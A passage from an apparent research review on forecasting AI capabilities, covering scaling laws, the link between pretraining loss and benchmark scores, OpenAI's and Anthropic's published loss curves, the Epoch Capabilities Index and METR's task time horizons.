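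Small changes in the experiment also changed the trends. CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, showed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer options. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, using a test of answering questions in conversation. The dataset that seemed to give better scores at the same loss changed when they measured the loss on computer code instead of web text.

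The link between loss and ability is much steadier when the pretraining data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which the link held across changes in model size, network design and token vocabulary, as long as the data did not change. A laboratory can keep its data fixed for one series of models, but developers replace their data many times over several years.

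No one has found a measure that reliably works better than loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolated the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model during its training. On ARC Challenge, a sigmoid fitted to the loss was off by 7 percentage points, and an alternative based on other statistics of the model's token predictions was off by 2. On the easier version of the test, the alternative was off by 5 points, while a simple exponential curve fitted to the loss was almost exact.

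### Finding an ability while scores are still zero

A model that solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measures success rates this low by letting models attempt each problem until one or two answers pass, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The number of passes divided by the number of attempts estimates the success rate.

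The researchers assumed that the loss on each token of a correct answer falls as a power law in model size, N. Multiplying the token probabilities together gives a success rate of exp(−cN^(−α)), much like OpenAI's formula for HumanEval. They trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's HumanEval score, with an error of 0.05%. But the next largest model had at least 1.5 billion parameters, and training text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest model used at most 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest.

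On some tasks, success rates rose faster than the formula predicts, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. The method also fails on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide any real skill, and it takes a lot of computation when success is rare.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) instead gave weak models extra training on the task itself. Models that could only guess when shown a few examples in a prompt did better after this fine-tuning, and training on more examples allowed even weaker models to improve. The researchers fitted a curve to how the loss at which models began to improve changed with the number of training examples. They then extended the curve back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which models should acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

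On four tests, including MMLU and the school maths problems of GSM8K, the method predicted the loss at which the ability appears to within 0.1, and often much more closely. An error of 0.1 matters, because a tenfold increase in Chinchilla's compute lowers its predicted loss by less than that. In the best cases, the method worked using models trained with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. Snell and colleagues chose tests on which larger models had already succeeded, so they knew there was a threshold to find.

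Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (November 2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, extend the range of prediction by making a test gradually easier. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they let a stronger model influence its choice of each token. Scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. On GSM8K, models in the public Delphi series trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored close to zero. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upwards scored above 7%.

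Help and compute are roughly interchangeable. In the team's formula, the score is a sigmoid of β₁ log₁₀C + β₂H + β₃, with a fitted floor and ceiling, where C is compute and H is the level of help. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, raising H from 0 to 0.5 would improve the score as much as using about 32 times the compute. To predict the large model's score without help, the researchers fit the formula to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero and C to the large model's compute.

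The team used Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³. The prediction was within 3 percentage points of the actual score, 25.9%, while a sigmoid fitted only to the scores without hints was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without. The sigmoid was a weak baseline, because the scores without hints gave it almost nothing to fit. The team did not compare hints with the two-step method. Held, who released the Delphi series, had applied that method to the same large model by fitting the second step on other developers' models.

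The 3-point result also depended on a stronger model that could see the full solutions, and on averaging three training runs at each smaller budget. With one run per budget, the average error over all the forecasts from this series rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. Like the fine-tuning method, the hint method works only on problems that someone has already solved.

### Spotting a good coding agent early

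Base models, which have only been pretrained, usually can't operate the tools that a coding agent needs, so they score near zero on agent tests whatever their potential. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, get around this by replaying the work of agents that succeeded. They ran the task's tests after each change an agent made to the program, to find the first change that made the tests pass. They then gave a base model everything up to that change.

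The team, based mainly at the chip company NVIDIA, measured the probability each base model assigned to the successful change, whether it could pick that change out from failed ones, and whether it could write a working change of its own in up to 32 attempts. Across ten base models, the rank correlations between these measures and the finished versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software projects, were 0.96, 0.87 and 0.95. The correlation for HumanEval, a test on which OpenAI had forecast scores well in 2023, was −0.39, so base models that were better at short programming problems tended, if anything, to become worse agents.

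The developers of these ten models used different methods after pretraining, which might have affected the ranking. When Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical further training, the models ranked in the order the measurements predicted, though the match was weaker for some measurements when the replayed work came from other tests.

A laboratory could use this to choose which model to develop further, but it doesn't predict how good an agent trained with ten times the compute would be. It also relies on agents that can already do the task, here some of the strongest available in 2026, so it can't detect an ability that no AI has yet shown.

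### Cheaper measurements

Truong and colleagues use item response theory, a method from the design of school exams. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, z. The chance of a correct answer is σ(d(θ − z)), where d describes how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With d = 1, a model of ability 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2.

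Once researchers know from earlier models how hard each question is, they can test a new model on only a few well-chosen ones. In the team's data, ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, so they could extrapolate it directly without using the loss. They used 50 questions per benchmark to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better model with 1 billion parameters. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the best standard method, which used every question, on four of ten benchmarks and about as accurate on three. Their method failed on the other three, where nearly all the questions were equally hard.

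Abilities estimated on easy questions also predicted scores on harder ones. For example, abilities estimated on the easy version of the ARC science test predicted scores on ARC Challenge. The method lets researchers make a scaling forecast with far fewer resources, but it needs difficulty estimates from models that have already attempted the questions, so it can't extend the forecast to tests that are too hard for every existing model.

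*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) derives a few underlying measures of capability from the benchmark scores of about a hundred public models, without training new ones. On several tasks that Wei's team had called emergent, scores rose along smooth sigmoid curves as these measures increased. The same approach predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5. Forecasting future models this way would still require predicting how the underlying measures will grow.

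### How far ahead the forecasts have reached

| Forecast | What it predicted | Increase in compute | Factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Loss on code | 10,000 | 4 |
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | Short programming problems | 1,000 | 3 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, loss step | Loss on science answers | 3,800 | 3.6 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, score step | Science questions | About 50 | 1.7 |
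| van Adrichem and colleagues | School maths problems | 1,000 | 3 |
| Snell and colleagues | Loss at which an ability appears | Up to 4 | 0.6 |
| Hu and colleagues | Short programming problems | At most 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | Ranking of coding agents | None | 0 |

Truong and colleagues extrapolated over training compute only up to models with 1 billion parameters, mainly to rank datasets, so their method has no comparable entry.

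If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase about 3,000-fold (3.5 factors of ten) in five years and almost ten-million-fold (7 factors of ten) in ten years. To forecast AGI for 2031, a forecaster therefore has to extrapolate about as far as the longest successful predictions did, and about twice as far for 2036. The distance would be greater if measured in effective compute, which also counts improvements in training methods.

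The long predictions in the table had an advantage over a forecast of AGI because the small models used to fit the loss or score trend were built in much the same way as the large one. Over five years, developers will change their data, which can shift the relation between loss and scores. They will probably also do much more RL, but the ScaleRL experiments extended their curves by less than a factor of three in RL compute.

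The targets were also easy to specify. Each was a set of short problems with known answers, and for GSM8K the researchers had full worked solutions. Most paid work has no comparable set of solved examples, and no one knows the loss at which a model could do it. Forecasters may be better able to predict average performance across many tests than particular abilities. Lourie's team re-examined the individual tasks from Gadre's study and found them very irregular, but Gadre's team had found clearer trends after averaging results over dozens of tests.

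## What the records of released models show

Researchers can vary one thing at a time in experiments on small models, but no laboratory can afford to train hundreds of variants of its largest model. At that size, forecasters have to rely on the record of what companies released, when, and how well it did on tests. Until late 2026 this record lacked pretraining loss, the central quantity in the scaling laws, because the leading laboratories rarely disclosed it. OpenAI published its losses on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December. Both companies were taking part in a debate about slowing AI development, in which Pachocki had proposed that developers agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they could better understand and monitor their models.

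### OpenAI's curve

OpenAI measured each model's loss after pretraining and before RL, on a fixed sample of the company's own code that was kept out of the training data. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026), a summary of Pachocki's figures, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

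Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, was an exception, with a loss of 0.876. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

Cotra and Denain's fitted rate of 0.022 a year for the period before February 2026 therefore averages an early drop and a long plateau. Their rate since then, 0.156 a year, is based on only a few models and excludes the unreleased one. The size of the speed-up also depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of four to ten times, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

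One possible explanation is delayed investment. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had, by common account, failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later, enough time for another large training run. On this view, OpenAI fixed its technical problems, applied the research it had saved up, and used compute it already had. gw considers this the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

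AI may also be speeding up the research itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this possibility.

Part of the change could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but points out that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. OpenAI also adopted a new token vocabulary with GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for it. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 95 has a loss of about 0.95. If the new vocabulary splits code into fewer tokens and the chart doesn't correct for this, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 more than the chart suggests, and the plateau was less flat and the speed-up smaller than they look. This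 wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless the vocabulary changed again.

The most useful missing data is the training compute of each model. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. The 2026 models would lie on the same curve of loss against compute as the older ones if OpenAI had merely resumed scaling, and below it if its methods had improved. Losses on ordinary prose would also help, because a developer can lower its loss on code by training on more code. Raschka mentions the choice of how much code to include as a likely source of gains.

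These explanations imply different forecasts. A company can catch up on delayed scaling only once, so if that is the explanation, loss would soon fall more slowly again. Researchers could keep finding better methods, especially if AI helps. Pachocki thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive as soon as 2027.

### A forecast from loss thresholds

Pachocki also connects particular losses to particular abilities. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling from 0.732 at the measured rate of 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in February 2027 and 0.68 by the end of March. At the old rate of 0.022 a year, it would reach 0.70 in spring 2028 and 0.68 in spring 2029.

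The link between loss and abilities is the weaker part of the forecast. Nobody had published a prediction that new mathematics would arrive at 0.76. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented on the chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". Du's team likewise found the threshold in its experiments only by training models past it. One threshold found afterwards does not show how far apart thresholds usually are.

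OpenAI also trained the model at 0.76 with different RL from its predecessors. A base model at 0.80 might have produced the same results with better RL, and one at 0.76 might not have done so with the RL of 2024. A loss threshold therefore holds only as long as post-training stays the same.

"Transformative" has no agreed test either, so almost any impressive result in 2027 could count as a success for the forecast. To make it testable, Pachocki would need to name tasks and give the probability that a model at 0.70 can do them. Researchers can use the hint and fine-tuning methods to make such predictions for problems with known solutions, but unsolved mathematics problems have no solutions to give as hints. Pachocki has access to unpublished results and smaller test runs, so the expectation deserves some weight as an expert's judgement, though much less than a scaling law for abilities would.

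### One scale for many benchmarks

Checking whether loss tracks ability requires a measure of ability that covers both GPT-3.5 and the models of late 2026. No single benchmark does this well, because new models get nearly full marks on old tests and old models score close to zero on new ones.

Ho and colleagues (2025) describe a solution in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI uses for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They use item response theory, the exam method that Truong's team applied to single questions, but give each whole benchmark one difficulty. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that this puts models and benchmarks on one scale even if each model has results for only some of the benchmarks.

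For example, suppose a model from 2024 scores 82% on an easy test and 18% on a hard one. With a standard sigmoid, these scores put its ability 1.5 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.5 units below the hard test's, so the two difficulties are 3 units apart. If an older model scored 50% on the easy test, its ability equals that test's difficulty. If a newer model scored 60% on the hard test, its ability is 0.4 units above that test's difficulty. The newer model is therefore 3.4 units above the older one, even though they never took the same test.

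The comparison depends on having models with scores on both tests, and it assumes that a single number can describe ability. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues used an earlier version of the idea, *observational scaling laws*, which had several underlying measures instead of one. They found that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into ability.

The units of the ECI come from the statistical model. Ten points near the bottom of the scale needn't represent the same amount of ability as ten points near the top, just as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 isn't the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. Claims that progress has sped up therefore depend on the choice of scale, because a different one could change the shape of the curve.

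The ECI can also measure algorithmic efficiency when combined with estimates of training compute. If a new model matches the score of a year-old one with a sixth of the training compute, efficiency has risen sixfold in a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the average gain is about sixfold a year, but their estimate depends on compute figures that companies mostly keep secret. Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders have typically guessed too high. If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent models more than that of older ones, efficiency has risen faster than Ho and colleagues estimate.

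Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, RL and generating training data.

According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied that record. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, with a range of 152 to 158, so the best score rose by roughly 16 to 22 points in a year, somewhat faster than the trend of 14.

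### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's reply to OpenAI combined the two measures. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists the values from Kaplan's charts. The scores below come from Anthropic's version of the ECI. According to *Epoch AI*, another page of the same notes, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly private. Few results link the private tests to the public ones, so its scores differ from Epoch AI's. For example, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 on Anthropic's scale and 174 on the public one.

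| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
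| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Like GPT-4o and o3, the three Sonnet models have equal loss but unequal scores, which span 10.5 points. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o mainly through better pretraining, which lowered its loss by 0.028, and it scored ten points higher. Ranking OpenAI's models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 above o3, although GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower. Among more recent models, Fable 5.1 scored almost five points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. An internal Anthropic model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238) but also a lower score (175.8).

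Measuring loss after RL instead of before wouldn't solve the problem, because loss reflects how well a model predicts text that others wrote. RL trains the model to write its own text, such as pages of working that lead to a correct answer. Pachocki concedes that this kind of reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

The 22-point ECI gap between GPT-4o and o3 reflects both RL and the much longer answers that o3 writes. Longer answers use more compute each time the model runs, and the ECI does not adjust for this. RL taught o3 to make use of the extra length, so the two causes are hard to separate even in principle.

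Open-weight models allow a broader estimate because anyone can download them and measure their loss on the same text. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, November 2026) found that among open-weight reasoning models with the same loss, ECI scores rose over time about half as fast as the best open-weight score (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web text or mixed data.

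That half includes the effects of all training after pretraining, including imitation of better examples, so RL alone accounts for less than half. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure also applies to the leading closed models, but it gives forecasters a rough idea of how much they would miss by tracking only loss.

Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for RL and related methods to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. If so, a forecaster who assumes that loss must fall further first would predict that milestone too late. Chess experiments by Shen's team suggest that better pretraining would at least reduce the amount of RL needed to reach it, because models with lower loss gained more from the same RL.

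### Comparing the two companies

The losses for Claude Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) can't be compared directly because Anthropic and OpenAI used different texts, and some texts are much easier to predict than others. Repeated boilerplate, for example, might have a very low loss under both models. The models' tokenizers may also split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

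The percentage by which each curve has fallen isn't a fair comparison either, because each dataset has its own unknown floor. OpenAI's loss has fallen by 23% since GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's by 24% since Claude 1, which had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. If OpenAI's floor were 0.60 and Anthropic's 0.10, OpenAI would have removed 59% of its avoidable loss and Anthropic 36%. Other floors could reverse the order. Scoring the models per character on the same test text would allow a fair comparison, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could set up such a test without much difficulty.

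Trends within one company are more informative. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.025 a year from then until April 2026, and by 0.043 a year from April to an internal model in November. Even with that unreleased model included, Anthropic's speed-up is smaller than OpenAI's. METR also finds it less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, as Techkoll reports.

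The curves could become less informative if companies adopted limits based on them. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a developer could let it look worse with little effect on sales. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training and leaving the test data in an unfamiliar format. Larsen and colleagues give the cruder example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite loss on any text containing that letter but could still be extremely capable. If developers used such methods, forecasters would see loss plateau while abilities continued to improve.

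### Why the causes stay uncertain

METR finds no acceleration in OpenAI's scores in 2026, on either the ECI or METR's own capability index. The scores should have risen faster that year if a faster fall in loss caused faster progress in ability. On Anthropic's scale, OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while loss did not change, and 27 points in the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, while loss fell by 0.141. Its yearly gain fell from about 24 points to 17.

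METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested on 5 December 2026 that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many output tokens, and that OpenAI's progress has shifted between the two. Their research note was reviewed less closely than METR's reports. Both kinds of progress raise a model's ECI score, but only the first lowers its loss. This explanation fits the figures for o1 and o3. It would also fit Ord's prediction that the returns to RL would shrink and pretraining would make up the difference. But the same figures could mean that a lower loss on OpenAI's code is worth fewer points than it seems, and we can't tell these possibilities apart from a record of released models.

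The causes of the 2024 speed-up are also hard to separate. Heavier use of RL, more compute at the time of use and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within a few months of one another, so their timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hadn't focused on work under such limits. If so, part of the acceleration reflects which skills developers trained and which skills the benchmarks measure.

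A frontier trend can also mislead because it combines different companies. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist separated the ECI by laboratory. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. The frontier followed OpenAI's trend while OpenAI led after its speed-up, and later followed Anthropic's. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up later because it adopted large-scale RL a year after OpenAI did. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with its research.

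Adopting RL late would produce a one-time gain, while AI help with research could produce gains that grow as the models improve. The Sonnet scores complicate nostalgebraist's account. Claude 3.7 scored 7.6 points higher than Claude 3.6 at the same loss in early 2025, so Anthropic was already getting large gains from later training. The account could still be right, since the company may have scaled RL up much further in the autumn.

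Released models also lag behind the ones companies have internally. Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which was released later that year. The strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, which is about half a year of progress if points on Anthropic's scale are similar in size to those on the public scale. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's as the public gets them. Companies also choose when to release models, so several releases close together can look like a burst of progress.

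A laboratory could settle much of this by training an old base model and a new one, each with both an old RL recipe and a new one. If, for example, the old base with the old RL scored 130, changing only the base raised the score to 145, changing only the RL raised it to 150, and changing both raised it to 175, then pretraining would add 15 points by itself, RL 20, and the combination a further 10. Testing all four models with the same limit on answer length would separate out the effect of longer answers. Outsiders can run versions of this experiment on open-weight models, but only the companies have the parameters and training data for the models that set the records.

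## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

The Epoch Capabilities Index can rank models, but a score of 174 doesn't correspond to any particular piece of work. METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

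### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, picking out the script from a list of four files takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

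METR first hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

They then had each AI model attempt every task about eight times, scored the results automatically, and fitted a logistic curve:

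p = σ(k(log₂h − log₂t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, k sets the steepness, and σ is the standard sigmoid. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and an invented steepness of 0.6, the curve gives these values:

| Task length | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
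| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

This curve crosses 80% at 24 minutes, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary from one task to another. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

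Employers often need much higher reliability, which is harder to measure. The example curve reaches 99% at 36 seconds, but that figure is unreliable. METR estimated in January 2026 that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

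### From seven months to four

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mainly because of confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes. The long-run doubling time did not change, but recent growth looked faster.

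| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The revised suite lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks.

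The difficulty of a tenfold increase in time horizon also depends on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length. It found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which may explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024. But horizons kept growing about as fast after passing 30 minutes.

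### Running out of long tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. The revised suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In its February 2026 progress report, METR already called the suite nearly saturated.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for the newly released Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or over a year of progress even at the faster rate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, David Rein of METR warned on Twitter about how noisy the estimate was. Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on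 older models.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* found no further update by early October.

METR resumed in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has a horizon of about a working week and that the doubling time is 3.6 months. The longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but only for a while. On the example curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon would still complete 23% of tasks that take 160 hours, so METR needs month-long tasks to measure today's models well. Paying several people to attempt each one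 would be slow and expensive.

The slope of the trend is better known than any single horizon. If the suite happens to contain easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole line without tilting it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that nobody had completed. A consistent error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose fast times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. The true trend would then be steeper.

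*How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 prompts shaped the debate about AI in 2025, and that the horizon may add little to a plain accuracy score. The first objection was fair, and METR's longer tasks partly address it. The second is partly right, since the horizon is calculated from the same passes and failures as an accuracy score. But converting those results into hours lets researchers compare models even when the task suite changes, though how well this works depends on how well task length predicts difficulty.

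### From an hour to a working month

Kwa and colleagues chose one working month, 167 hours, as a milestone because new employees often start being useful after about that long. Going from one-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks takes 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). That is 52 months if task length doubles every seven months, and 30 months if it doubles every four.

The table repeats this calculation starting from the horizons of four models. GPT-6 Astra's figure comes from the newer tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

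| Model | 50% horizon | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at seven months each | Date at four months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 7.4 | June 2029 | August 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 5.0 | October 2028 | July 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.8 | April 2028 | May 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | About 40 hours | 2.1 | November 2027 | May 2027 |

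The seven-month forecast moved 19 months earlier over this period, while the four-month forecast moved by only three. Progress since early 2025 has therefore stayed close to the four-month trend. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was mid-2029, but they noted that the trend since 2024 would put the date at about 2027.

Cotra also expected slower progress. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours by the autumn.

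Requiring 80% reliability adds about 2.3 doublings, since the 80% horizon is roughly a fifth as long. That delays the month-long milestone by 16 months at the slower rate and nine at the faster one.

### What drives the trend

Falling error rates could make the length of tasks that AI can complete grow exponentially. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.5%, it has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so the horizon doubles at a steady pace as long as the error rate halves at a steady pace.

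Models have also become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in two. GPT-4 gave up too early in eight and o1 in 16, though the tasks o1 failed were harder.

RL is an obvious possible cause, because it trains models on multi-step tasks. In August 2025, however, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found that large increases in RL had not yet produced a jump above the trend. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 3.6 hours on the revised suite. Six months later, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, a doubling every 3.4 months. The increase from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra implies a doubling about every 3.7 months.

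That continues the fast trend since 2024, which has lasted longer than a brief boost from RL would have. Ord thought RL spending at the leading laboratories was already close to pretraining spending by late 2025 and could not grow so quickly after that. If RL had been the only cause, the trend should have slowed in 2026. Better pretraining may have kept it going, since OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in February 2026.

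### If compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues link the horizon to compute through a model of how AI companies improve their methods. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Companies raise A by running experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

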